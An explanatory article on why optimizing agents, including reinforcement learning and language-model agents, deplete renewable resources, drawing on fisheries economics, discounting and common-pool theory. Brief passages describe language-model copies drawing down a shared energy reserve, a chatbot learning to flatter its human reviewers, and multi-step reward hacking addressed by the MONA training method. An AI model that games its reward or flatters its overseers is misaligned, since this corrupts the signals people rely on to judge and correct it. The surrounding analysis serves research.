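# Why optimizing agents deplete the renewable processes that generate their reward

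## Renewable stocks, sustainable harvests and reward

A renewable stock is a quantity that people or programs can harvest and that regrows at a rate set by how much is left. Fish in a bay are the standard example, because fish caught this year can't breed next year. Ecologists and economists worked out much of the theory for fisheries in the 1950s, but it applies to any stock that regrows in this way. A recommendation system draws on its users' interest, which can fade and return. A language model that learns from a question-and-answer site depends on a community continuing to write answers.

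In artificial intelligence, reward is the number that scores an agent at each time step. Here it is the harvest, or something that rises with the harvest. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such agents usually maximize a discounted sum,

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later relative to reward now. With γ = 0.95, a fish caught ten steps from now counts for about 0.60 of a fish caught today.

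An agent that depletes its stock lowers its own later reward, so self-interest alone gives it a reason to hold back. It is therefore puzzling that a reward maximizer would ever cause depletion. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argued that a lone agent could always improve on a strategy that exhausts its private supply by adopting a more sustainable one. This is true only if the agent gives later reward enough weight. They built a simulated orchard in which apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that loses all its apples stays bare until the game resets. A single RL agent learned to harvest the orchard efficiently without exhausting it. Groups of the same learners stripped it in every game for a long stretch of training.

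Language-model agents, which are large language models that repeatedly observe a situation and choose actions, can also deplete a renewable stock they depend on. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. When demand exceeded the reserve's maximum refill rate, the copies drew the reserve down and so reduced their own later supply. The researchers calculated that a different plan would have sustained the reserve under the same rules.

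The orchard and the energy reserve are both common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to exclude users and each unit one user takes leaves less for the others. A resource can be renewable without being common-pool, such as the fish in a private pond with one user, or common-pool without being renewable, such as an oil field tapped from several properties.

### Logistic growth and the maximum sustainable yield

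The simplest model of a renewable stock is logistic growth, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838. Let S be the stock and K its carrying capacity, the level at which an unharvested stock stops growing. Let r be the growth rate, meaning the proportional growth per time step of a stock that is very small compared with K. Growth in one step is then

F(S) = rS(1 − S/K).

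The term rS is the growth the stock would have if nothing limited it, and 1 − S/K is the fraction of that growth that remains after crowding. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is near K, because food and space run short. It is zero at S = 0 and at S = K, and largest in between.

With a harvest H, next year's stock is S + F(S) − H. If H equals F(S), the stock stays where it is, and H is a sustainable yield. Every level between 0 and K has its own sustainable yield. To find the largest, write growth as rS − rS²/K and set its slope, r − 2rS/K, to zero. The solution is S = K/2, and putting this back into the formula gives

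F(K/2) = r × (K/2) × (1/2) = rK/4.

The largest harvest that a renewable stock can sustain indefinitely is called the maximum sustainable yield, or MSY. The fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer wrote of a "maximum equilibrium catch" and applied the theory to North Pacific halibut in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (1954). MSY remains prominent in fisheries law.

A stock with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4 per year has a maximum sustainable yield of 0.4 × 1,000 / 4 = 100 tonnes a year, reached when the stock is 500 tonnes. A stock of 700 and a stock of 300 both grow by 84 tonnes a year, so either can support a catch of 84 indefinitely. Fishing the stock down from 700 to 300 therefore brings in an extra 400 tonnes once and leaves the sustainable yearly catch at 84 tonnes, but the harvester loses the margin for error.

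A stock can fall without harming later harvests. An untouched stock of 1,000 has zero growth, and reducing it to 500 raises its growth to 100. Depletion means a fall below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), where each further tonne removed reduces growth. Collapse means a fall to zero, or to a level from which the stock does not recover in the period considered. Lingcod off the Pacific coast of the United States were depleted but did not collapse. According to QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, heavy fishing had reduced the lingcod to about 27% of their MSY level by 1993. Managers cut catches sharply after 1999, and the stock was back above that level by 2004, helped by an unusually large generation of young fish.

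The logistic curve is a simplification. Fisheries models that track the ages of fish tend to put the peak at 30 to 40% of the unharvested stock, rather than at half. The curve also leaves out the cost of fishing, other species and bad years, and omitting bad years matters a great deal.

### What a constant catch does

Suppose a fleet takes 110 tonnes a year from the same stock, starting from the full 1,000 tonnes. Growth never exceeds 100 tonnes a year, so no stock level can support this catch. About 600 tonnes remain after ten years, 487 after twenty, 367 after thirty and 69 after thirty-nine. The fleet takes the last fish in the fortieth year.

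The decline is slowest in the middle, near 500 tonnes, where growth almost covers the catch. The stock loses only about 10 tonnes a year there, so a manager might well take it for stable. Near the end it loses more than 60 tonnes a year. The catch is 110 tonnes in each of the first thirty-nine years, so an agent that observes only its reward has no warning of the decline during that time. Until year 44, its total reward also stays ahead of what a sustainable catch of 100 tonnes a year would have brought.

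In some real fisheries, catches appear stable for years and then suddenly drop to zero. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* (2024) describes this as one of three patterns that Mullon and colleagues found when they analyzed 1,519 series of landings (fish brought ashore), which included 366 collapses.

A catch below the maximum is not automatically safe either. To see which stocks can support 90 tonnes a year, set growth equal to the catch:

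0.4S(1 − S/1,000) = 90, so S = 500 ± √25,000.

The two solutions are about 342 and 658 tonnes. At 700 tonnes the stock grows by 84 a year, less than the catch of 90, so it falls toward 658. At 500 tonnes it grows by 100, so it rises toward 658. The upper equilibrium is therefore stable. The lower one is unstable, because a stock slightly above 342 rises and a stock slightly below it keeps falling. A fleet that takes 90 a year from a starting stock of 300 tonnes exhausts it in the fourteenth year, although 90 is under the maximum sustainable yield. Cutting the catch to 80 at the start would have saved the stock, since it grows by 84 at 300 tonnes.

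As the catch rises toward 100, the two equilibria move closer together, and at 100 they merge at S = 500. A stock above 500 then falls to that level, but a stock below it shrinks to nothing unless the fleet reduces its catch. QuantEcon calls this a knife-edge and simulates the risk of collapse with r = 0.5, where the maximum sustainable yield is 125 tonnes. Each simulated fishery began with a stock of 500 tonnes, and its yearly growth varied randomly by a moderate amount. Under a fixed quota of 125 tonnes, 68.5% of 2,000 fisheries collapsed within a hundred years.

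None of the simulated stocks collapsed when the fleet instead kept its effort constant, for example by spending the same number of boat-days at sea each year. Constant effort removes a fixed share of the stock, here a quarter, so the catch falls after a bad year. In calm conditions, constant effort and a fixed quota bring in the same average catch. The result depends on the amount of noise in the simulation, but at any noise level a fixed quota takes a larger share of a stock as the stock shrinks.

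### The critical stock

The threshold of 342 tonnes exists only because the fleet takes 90 tonnes a year regardless of the stock's size. If fishing stops, a logistic stock recovers from any level above zero. Even a stock of 10 tonnes would grow to more than 500 in fourteen years.

Some stocks have a threshold that remains when nobody harvests. Animals that hunt in packs, or that struggle to find mates when they are scarce, may do worse per head as their numbers fall. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. In a weak Allee effect, growth slows at low numbers but stays positive. In a strong one, growth turns negative below a critical stock A. A common formula adds one factor to the logistic,

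F(S) = cS(S/A − 1)(1 − S/K),

where c is a positive constant. Between A and K growth is positive. Below A the middle factor is negative, and the stock shrinks even with no harvest.

Field measurements of a critical stock are scarce, because few populations have good records at very low numbers. The gray wolves south of Lake Superior are an exception, because biologists counted them as they spread after returning to the region in the 1970s. Stenglein and Van Deelen (2016), in *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves*, compared growth per head with population size from 1980 to 2011. The fitted growth rate was negative below roughly 20 wolves and highest at about 135. In their simulations, wolves that traveled far but could detect mates only nearby were the most likely to die out or show an Allee effect. The real population grew past the threshold, but it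 had some immigration from Minnesota, which probably helped. An isolated stock would not have that immigration.

The evidence for fish is less direct. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) analyses records of cod off the south coast of Newfoundland from 1959 to 2017. In standard models, spawning fish produce more surviving young per head as they become fewer. Models that allow the opposite, an Allee effect, fitted these cod far better once the records included years of low numbers. The estimated threshold at which recovery begins to weaken was near 90,000 tonnes of spawning fish, about 45% of the largest spawning stock on record, though narrower starting assumptions lowered it to between 60,000 and 65,000 tonnes. The study is strong evidence for an Allee effect in cod but much weaker evidence for a critical stock, because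 this threshold is not an estimate of where an unfished population would start to shrink.

*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, by the economist Maureen Cropper, shows that when a stock has a critical level and starts low enough, a sole owner does best by harvesting it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. The reason is clearest below the critical level, where sparing the remaining animals earns nothing because they will die out anyway. An agent that harvests them has made no mistake, although whoever reduced the stock to that level may have.

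### Three ways to lose a source of reward

People sometimes describe an AI system as "using up" its source of reward, and the phrase covers three different losses.

The stock may shrink, so that fewer fish are left, fewer users come back, or fewer volunteers write answers. The equations above apply at least roughly to this case, and a lighter harvest lets the stock regrow if it is still above any critical level.

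The stock may survive while its signal stops being informative. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on scores from human reviewers, and the chatbot learns to flatter them. There are as many reviewers as before, and they are just as willing to read, but a high score is no longer good evidence of a good answer. The company has to change what it asks the reviewers to judge, or check their scores against something else, because giving them a rest would not help.

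A resource may also not be renewable at all. An oil field has a growth rate of r = 0, so its maximum sustainable yield is zero and any extraction permanently reduces it. A fixed set of secret test questions is similar, because a question that leaks into a model's training data permanently loses its value as a test. The owner can decide how fast to use up such a resource but cannot harvest it sustainably.

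### Four causes of depletion

Four causes can lead a reward-maximizing agent to deplete a stock that regrows and is not yet too low to save. Discounting can make a large harvest now worth more to the agent than all the later harvests it destroys. When agents share a stock, each keeps everything it takes, while the whole group bears the loss of regrowth. An agent that overestimates the stock's size or growth rate chooses a harvest that would be sustainable only if its estimate were correct. An agent learning by trial and error sees the gain from a heavier harvest at once but the loss many steps later, so it may learn to overharvest well before it learns to stop.

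## How discounting can make depletion the best plan

The copies of the model that drew down the energy reserve had to share it, but depletion can happen without sharing. A sole owner who discounts later harvests may do best by running the stock down, even when they know exactly how it grows.

### How much stock to leave

A sole owner harvests the logistic stock described above. At each step the stock grows and the owner then harvests, leaving S tonnes. The owner's reward is proportional to the catch. Catching fish costs nothing, and nothing limits how much the owner can take in one step.

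Now consider one more tonne. If the owner takes it, it brings a reward of 1 today. If the owner leaves it in the water, next step's stock is larger by 1 + F′(S) tonnes, where F′(S) is the slope of the growth curve, meaning the extra growth that comes from one extra tonne of stock. The owner can take all of that at the next step, and its worth today is γ(1 + F′(S)). Leaving the tonne pays as long as this is more than 1, so the best stock to leave satisfies

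γ(1 + F′(S)) = 1.

Another way to write this is F′(S) = d, where d = (1 − γ)/γ is the discount rate. It works like an interest rate: the owner is indifferent between 1 tonne now and 1 + d tonnes a step later. The slope of the logistic curve is r(1 − 2S/K), and setting that equal to d gives the target

S* = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

An owner who doesn't discount (d = 0) leaves a stock of K/2, the MSY level. Any discounting puts the target below K/2, so under these assumptions every discounting owner depletes the stock to some degree. When d is small compared with r, the depletion is slight, and the catch at the target, (rK/4)(1 − d²/r²), stays close to its maximum of rK/4. If d is equal to or larger than r, the target is zero and the best plan is to liquidate the stock by taking everything at once.

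With K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, an owner with γ = 0.95 leaves about 434 tonnes and catches about 98 per step, close to the maximum of 100. With γ = 0.8, the owner leaves about 188 tonnes and catches about 61 per step. Below γ = 0.714, d exceeds r and the owner takes the whole stock.

When γ = 0.8, a catch of one tonne at every future step is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 4 tonnes today. Starting from a full stock of 1,000 tonnes, the best plan takes about 812 tonnes immediately and 61 at each later step, which is worth 1,056. Taking the whole stock immediately destroys the fishery and is worth 1,000. Fishing the stock down to 500 and then taking the maximum sustainable yield of 100 per step forever is worth only 500 + 4 × 100 = 900, so an owner who had to choose between the last two plans would destroy the fishery.

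The same rule makes an owner rebuild a stock that is below the target. With γ = 0.95 and only 100 tonnes, the owner catches nothing for six steps, until the stock has passed 434 tonnes. Nævdal and Skonhoft (2018) proved in *New insights from the canonical fisheries model* that there is a range of low stocks at which the owner should not fish, even when each extra tonne caught is worth less than the one before. Their proof requires that the growth rate exceed the discount rate and that the first tonne caught have finite value. The second condition might not hold for a hungry village.

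A limit on the catch can protect a stock from an owner who would like to liquidate it. If the owner's one boat can take at most 80 tonnes a step, the best plan at a low γ is to fish at full capacity every step. Even then, a stock that starts at 1,000 tonnes settles near 724 tonnes.

### The length of a time step

Whether the owner conserves or liquidates the stock depends on how d compares with r over the same time step, so the same γ can lead to conservation in one problem and liquidation in another. At γ = 0.99, the discount rate is about 0.0101, and the owner liquidates any stock that regrows by less than about 1% per step.

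A stock that grows by 40% a year when it is small grows by about 2.8% a month, 0.65% a week or 0.09% a day. With γ = 0.99 per decision, an owner who decides once a month keeps roughly 320 tonnes, while one who decides weekly or daily takes the whole stock. A factor of 0.99 per day amounts to 0.026 per year, which is extreme impatience. To match a yearly factor of 0.95, the daily factor must be 0.99986.

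Agents that act often need a discount factor γ very close to 1 for slow regrowth to affect their plans. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which deals with agents that keep learning indefinitely, compares several discount factors and finds that all of them give approximately zero weight to a reward 6,000 steps away. An agent that acts once a second takes 6,000 steps in 100 minutes.

An owner with a constant γ will stick to the original plan. But evidence suggests that people and animals use discount rates that fall as rewards get further away in time, so a reward next week is worth much less to them than one today, while a reward in week 51 is worth about as much as one in week 50. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* shows that a planner with such rates runs the stock down early and intends to let it recover later. If the planner makes a new plan each year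 using the same falling rates, it keeps postponing the recovery.

### Clark's result and the cost of the last fish

Fisheries economists had not expected private owners to deplete their own stocks. According to *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015), a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), however high the discount rate. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, contradicted this in a 1971 article and went further in two articles in 1973. One was *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. In the other, published in *Science*, he wrote that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach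 could mean more fish*, 2007).

Clark's condition is stricter than d ≥ r because it allows for fishing costs. Extinction maximizes profit if catching the last fish is still profitable and the discount rate d is more than twice the growth rate r. The factor of two arises because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them, which gives the owner a second reason to leave some. As long as the last fish is profitable to catch, that saving can add at most another r to the return on a fish left in the water. Clark's example was the blue whale, with a growth rate of about 10% a year. In yearly steps, the condition becomes 1 + d > (1 + r)², and since 1.1² = 1.21, extinction is the most profitable plan at discount rates above 21%.

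The last fish often cost more to catch than they sell for. Suppose that a tonne sells for 1 and that catching it from a stock of S tonnes costs 200/S. At 200 tonnes the cost equals the price, so even an owner who cares nothing for the future stops there. The table compares an owner with these costs to the one who fishes at no cost, again with K = 1,000 and r = 0.4.

| γ | Tonnes left, no fishing cost | Catch per step | Tonnes left, cost 200/S | Catch per step |
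|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 487 | 100 | 577 | 98 |
| 0.95 | 434 | 98 | 543 | 99 |
| 0.90 | 361 | 92 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 188 | 61 | 418 | 97 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 91 |

With these costs, a patient owner keeps more than the MSY stock, and the owner with γ = 0.7, who would otherwise have caught every fish, leaves 350 tonnes.

Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, turned this into a general argument against an earlier model by the economist Vernon Smith, in which extinction is the best plan for any species that grows slowly enough. Smith assumed that twice as many fishermen and twice as many fish would give exactly twice the catch. Sinn objected that this would be plausible if the ocean doubled too. In an ocean of fixed size the fish are denser, so each fisherman should catch more and the total catch should more than double. With that change, the cost per fish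 rises without limit as the stock shrinks, and the owner always preserves some of it. Sinn allowed for two exceptions. Animals that herd or school, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch down to the last shoal. And if a species cannot recover once its stock falls below a critical level, and that level is higher than the one where fishing stops being profitable, the owner can drive it extinct while still making a profit.

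Clark later arrived at the same dividing line for a catch proportional to EᵅSᵝ, where E is fishing effort and S is the stock. Munro and Sumaila report that when α + β is greater than 1 and there is no critical stock, extinction is never optimal at any discount rate. When the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. This is because, as a fleet takes a fixed share of a dwindling stock, its cost per fish keeps rising if the sum is greater than 1 but stays level or falls otherwise.

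Researchers still disagree about how often depletion would be the most profitable plan in real fisheries. In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) estimated costs and growth for four fisheries, including the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that the most profitable stock was larger than the MSY stock in all of them. According to the University of Washington, the fleets would need 20 to 30% less effort for about the same catch once stocks had reached that size. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "regrettably, not baseless". Grafton's group rejected this in a published comment. Munro and Sumaila point out that α + β equals exactly 1 in the Grafton group's own estimates for one of the four fisheries, so Clark's theorem does not rule out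 extinction there. Four fisheries are also a small sample, and none of this evidence covers species that school tightly.

*Saving the Whales* (2004) examines whether regulation aimed only at profit could have saved the bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic. Under assumptions closer to the historical record than those common in fisheries models, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales. Under the common assumptions, regulation could have done both, but the study judges those assumptions implausible.

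An owner may also value the stock for its own sake. Economists call this existence value, and Munro and Sumaila note that it can restrain a public manager even where costs don't rise. In the model without costs, if each tonne left in the water brings a reward of only 0.1 per step, the owner with γ = 0.7 leaves about 143 tonnes instead of none.

### Why the starting stock matters

In the simple model, the owner's plan ends at the same stock whatever the starting stock. This is no longer true if rewards diminish or the growth curve has a critical level.

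Suppose the reward is the square root of the catch, so that each extra tonne adds less reward than the one before, and let γ be 0.7 again. Taking 1,000 tonnes at once brings a reward of 31.6. Taking 500 now and the remaining 600 (after growth) at the next step brings 22.4 + 0.7 × 24.5 = 39.5. The owner therefore spreads out the harvest. If the reward depends only on the catch, this only delays depletion, because an extra tonne left in the water still returns less than d at every stock level.

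A large stock can still be worth keeping if it makes harvesting more rewarding. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that with nonlinear benefits, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only when the stock starts small. In Cropper's later model, benefits rise with both the stock and the harvest, so an owner who starts with a large stock can settle at a level where the benefit of having more stock makes up for slow growth. Building a small stock up to that level would take too long to be worthwhile.

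*On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) gives a numerical example in which comparing d with r does not predict the best plan, because the plan also depends on the size of the stock. The stock grows by 10% per step when very small, and an extra unit of stock never adds more than 0.37 units of growth per step. At a discount rate of 10%, the owner never drives the stock extinct. At 45%, which is above the growth rate at every stock size, the owner still conserves a large stock but liquidates a small one. At 47%, the owner conserves medium-sized stocks and liquidates both small and large ones. Starting from a large stock, the owner would leave so little for the next step that liquidating the remainder would then be best, so taking everything immediately is better.

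Critical stocks create a threshold even when reward is proportional to the catch, and the stock's long-run fate depends on which side of the threshold it starts. Majumdar and Mitra (1983), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Non-Convex Technology*, proved that such a threshold exists for growth curves that rise slowly at first and then accelerate, as they do under an Allee effect.

The formula from the previous section, F(S) = cS(S/A − 1)(1 − S/K), shows where the threshold comes from. With a critical stock A of 200 tonnes, K = 1,000 and c = 0.19, growth peaks at about 100 tonnes a step. If γ is 0.9, an owner with 250 tonnes does best by waiting twelve steps for the stock to recover and then fishing sustainably. That plan is worth about 259 tonnes today, slightly more than catching all 250 now. With 240 tonnes, recovery starts from a smaller stock and takes thirteen steps, and the plan is worth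 only about 223, so the owner liquidates. Both stocks are above the critical level and would recover if left alone. A more patient owner would have a lower threshold, but Cropper showed that it always stays above A. This is because recovery can take arbitrarily long when the stock starts just above A. Cropper's result requires that fishing below the critical level is still profitable, so high fixed costs can prevent depletion.

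All of this assumes that growth is predictable. Random growth doesn't change the plan if reward is proportional to the catch and the stock never shrinks on its own. The owner can then use the average growth curve and leave the same S* as before, taking more after good years and less after bad ones. But with diminishing rewards or a critical stock, a run of bad years can do harm that good years don't undo. *Optimal exploitation of renewable resources under uncertainty and the extinction of species* (Mitra and Roy, 2006) gives conditions under which the best policy leads to extinction, to conservation, or to a threshold between them. These depend on the distribution of the shocks and how reward rises with harvest, as well as on growth and discounting, so two owners with the same γ and the same average growth may have opposite best plans.

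### Plans that end

An owner can also ignore the future because the task ends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a task with a fixed number of steps a finite-horizon problem. A tonne left after the end earns nothing, so the owner takes everything in the last step, even with γ = 1.

With ten steps, no discounting and the stock used above, the best plan leaves 500 tonnes after each of the first nine harvests and takes all 600 in the tenth. Anyone who watched only the first nine steps would think the fishery was well managed. If the fleet can take at most 150 tonnes a step, it can't take all 600 in the last step, so the best plan starts depleting the stock about seven steps before the end. An owner who could sell the remaining fish at a fair price after the last step would have no reason to deplete them.

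An uncertain ending has the same effect as discounting. If the owner has a 5% chance of losing the fishery for good at every step, and otherwise cares equally about all steps, the best plan is the one for γ = 0.95. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a closely related equivalence, that maximizing discounted reward is the same as maximizing average reward in a world that starts over with probability 1 − γ at each step. Restarts are on average 1/(1 − γ) steps apart, which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Resets between training episodes can cut off the future in much the same way.

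### Maximizing the average instead

If discounting causes the depletion, an obvious fix is to maximize the average reward per step over an indefinitely long run instead. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that discounting gives early costs more weight, while the average treats all times equally.

This works for the logistic stock. A single windfall adds nothing to an infinitely long average, so only the sustained catch counts, and the owner leaves 500 tonnes and takes 100 a step. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) states the general result that discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, approach the best average reward as γ approaches 1. The formula for S* likewise approaches K/2. The length of the time step no longer matters. A stock that regrows by half a percent per step is safe, although an owner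 with γ = 0.99 would liquidate it. The stock of 240 tonnes with a critical level of 200 is also safe, because waiting thirteen steps doesn't lower the long-run average.

A wait of thirteen thousand steps wouldn't lower the score either, which is a weakness of the criterion. An owner who starts fishing today gets the same score as one who first leaves a healthy stock idle for a century. Stocks of 700 and 300 tonnes also score the same because they sustain the same catch, even though the larger stock leaves more margin for error. *Sharp Convergence* treats the starting conditions as transient under the average, which is reasonable only if the system can recover from wherever it starts, and a collapsed stock can't. A planner with perfect knowledge avoids collapse, but an agent that is still learning might not.

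Learning is also harder with average reward. Many RL methods start with a guess at the future reward from each situation and repeatedly correct it, using the reward just received and the current guess for the next situation. The rule for a full round of corrections is called the Bellman operator. With γ below 1 it is a contraction, so each exact round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, a hundred rounds leave at most 0.6% of the original error. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the corresponding operator for average reward is not a contraction in any norm, that is, under any way of measuring the size of the error. There are proofs that the learning method converges, but they need restrictions that the discounted case doesn't.

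Designers may discount to keep training stable, even if they value later reward as much as earlier reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that with deep neural networks, a lower γ generally gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the task itself includes no discounting. This is harmless when the stock regrows quickly, but if it regrows by less than 1% per step, a designer who picks γ = 0.99 for stability has also made liquidating the stock the best plan, perhaps without noticing.

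### The case for short-sighted training

Some safety researchers want agents to look less far ahead. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a series of actions that together produce a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It proposes training the agent to maximize only the reward for its current action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Because later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, the agent has no reason to learn an opaque strategy that produces reward only many steps later. The agent still acts with some foresight, which comes from the overseer's estimates.

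To apply the method to the fishery, let A(S) be the overseer's approval for leaving S tonnes. The agent maximizes its catch plus A(S), so it stops fishing where leaving one more tonne in the water would raise approval by exactly one unit. If the overseer knows the true value of future harvests, discounted by γ, the agent leaves S*, as the far-sighted owner would. If approval doesn't depend on the stock, the agent takes everything.

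Slow depletion falls between these cases. Under the constant catch of 110 tonnes, a stock near 500 shrinks by only about 2% a step, and an overseer who looks at each step separately could easily approve all of them. An agent trained on long-run reward would have a reason to avoid this decline, at least if it had learned how the stock grows. But the same training would also encourage any long-term scheme that increases reward, including the kind that *MONA* is designed to prevent. Short-sighted training removes the agent's reason to avoid the decline, so the overseer has to know how fast the stock regrows and penalize each tonne removed.

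## What changes when several agents share one stock

A sole owner can later harvest any fish left in the water, but a user who shares the stock gets only part of them back. Suppose n users fish the stock from the last section at no cost. One user spares a tonne today, it survives until the next step, and all n users then split the catch equally. The spared tonne is worth γ(1 + F′(S))/n to the user who spared it. With γ = 0.95 and r = 0.4, that is at most 1.33 tonnes for a sole owner but at most 0.665 for each of two users, so neither has a reason to spare anything. Sharing with one other user has the same effect on the decision as halving a sole owner's γ to 0.475, which would lead the owner to take the whole stock.

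When several agents share a stock, another agent may catch the fish that one spares before the next step. In a 1919 report on the overfishing of Alaska's salmon, two US government biologists wrote that whatever one canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes the report as the earliest clear statement of the problem that Karpoff has found.

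### Open access

The economist H. Scott Gordon came to the problem through a survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, Canada, where lobster catches had stopped rising although the number of fishermen and traps kept growing. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that what people called depletion or overexploitation mostly reflected the sea's resources yielding no rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of harvesting. His equations did not describe how a stock grows over time. Schaefer added the logistic curve in 1957, and the result is now called the Gordon–Schaefer model.

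Let E be the fishing effort, for example the number of boats, and let q be the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. The fleet then catches qES. If a tonne sells for p and a boat costs c a year to run, the fleet's yearly profit is

(pqS − c)E.

Under open access, anyone may fish and no one limits the total. New boats enter as long as a boat earns more than it costs, and boats leave when it earns less. The cost c includes what the crew and the money could have earned elsewhere, so at zero profit nobody has a reason to enter or leave. That happens when

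S = c/(pq).

The growth rate does not appear in this formula. A faster-growing stock supports more boats and a larger catch, but the fleet still fishes it down to the same level.

Suppose again that K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, and that each boat catches 1% of the stock a year and costs as much to run for that year as one tonne of fish sells for. Then c/(pq) is 100 tonnes. Under open access, the fleet grows to 36 boats, which together catch 36 tonnes a year. A sole owner who doesn't discount would run 18 boats, leave 550 tonnes in the water and catch 99 tonnes a year. According to *Bioeconomic Models*, part of a manual from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), open-access effort in this model is always twice the most profitable effort.

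The fleet grows past 18 boats because each newcomer ignores the losses it causes the others. With 18 boats, each catches 5.5 tonnes a year and clears 4.5 after costs. A nineteenth boat lowers the stock a little, and each boat now catches 5.25. The newcomer clears 4.25 tonnes, while the other 18 boats lose 0.25 each, or 4.5 in all. Someone who owned all the boats would keep the nineteenth in port, because running it would reduce their total by 0.25 tonnes. Each further boat does more damage to the rest of the fleet, but boats keep entering until each catches one tonne and clears nothing.

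The table also includes fisheries with two and five owners, which fall between a sole owner and open access. Each owner chooses the number of boats that maximizes their own long-run profit, given the other owners' fleets. Profit is in tonnes of fish.

| Owners | Boats in all | Tonnes left | Catch per year | Total profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 550 | 99 | 81 |
| 2 | 24 | 400 | 96 | 72 |
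| 5 | 30 | 250 | 75 | 45 |
| Open access | 36 | 100 | 36 | 0 |

Nobody in this table discounts, yet two owners are enough to push the stock below the MSY level of 500 tonnes.

Cheaper fishing makes open access worse. If better engines halve the cost of running a boat, the open-access stock falls to 50 tonnes and the catch to 19 a year, and the fleet still makes no profit. Doubling the price of fish has the same effect on the stock and the catch. A sole owner with the cheaper boats would still leave 525 tonnes, and the owner's profit would rise from 81 to about 90. High costs can protect an unmanaged stock. If running a boat cost as much as six tonnes of fish sell for, boats would stop entering at 600 tonnes, and the stock would not be depleted. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018), in *Harvesting the Commons*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model: an unmanaged commons does not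 face destruction if the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting.

The fleet may also overshoot its equilibrium size. FAO simulates a fishery in which boats enter or leave in proportion to profit. Its equilibrium is 578 boats, but the fleet grows past 630 before losses drive boats out, and the fishery takes about fifty years to settle. When such a fleet is at its largest, the stock has only just fallen to c/(pq), and it keeps falling until enough boats have left. A logistic stock recovers from this, but a stock with a critical level might not. FAO warns that a stock survives open access only if the equilibrium is above that level.

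### The great fish war

Gordon's fishers respond only to current profit. This makes sense under open access, because newcomers would take most of what anyone saved. A fixed group of users who plan ahead might do better. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled such a group in *The Great Fish War*, with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Each user in the model knows how the stock grows and considers what the others will do.

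In this model, the stock is measured as a fraction of its carrying capacity. If the users leave y in the water, the next stock is yᵃ, where the growth exponent a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5. The reward is the logarithm of the catch, so each additional unit caught adds less reward, and catching nothing gives a reward of negative infinity.

The solution is an equilibrium, meaning that each user's plan is the best response to the plans of the others. Every user takes a fixed share of whatever stock there is. A sole owner leaves the share aγ. A user in a group treats the fish that the others will take as lost, so the rule becomes

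share left = aγ × (1 − share taken by the others).

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) works out the equilibrium for any number of users. With n users, the share left in the water is

aγ/(n − (n − 1)aγ).

For a = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, a sole owner leaves 47.5% of the stock, two users leave 31.1% and five leave 15.3%. In the long run, the sole owner catches 24.9% of carrying capacity per step, close to the maximum of 25%. Five users together catch 13.0%, or 2.6% each. If they split the sole owner's catch instead, each would get 5.0%.

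Making the users more patient barely helps. As γ approaches 1, the share of the stock left unharvested rises only to 33.3% with two users and 16.7% with five. However much each user cares about the future, it overharvests because the others will take most of what it saves.

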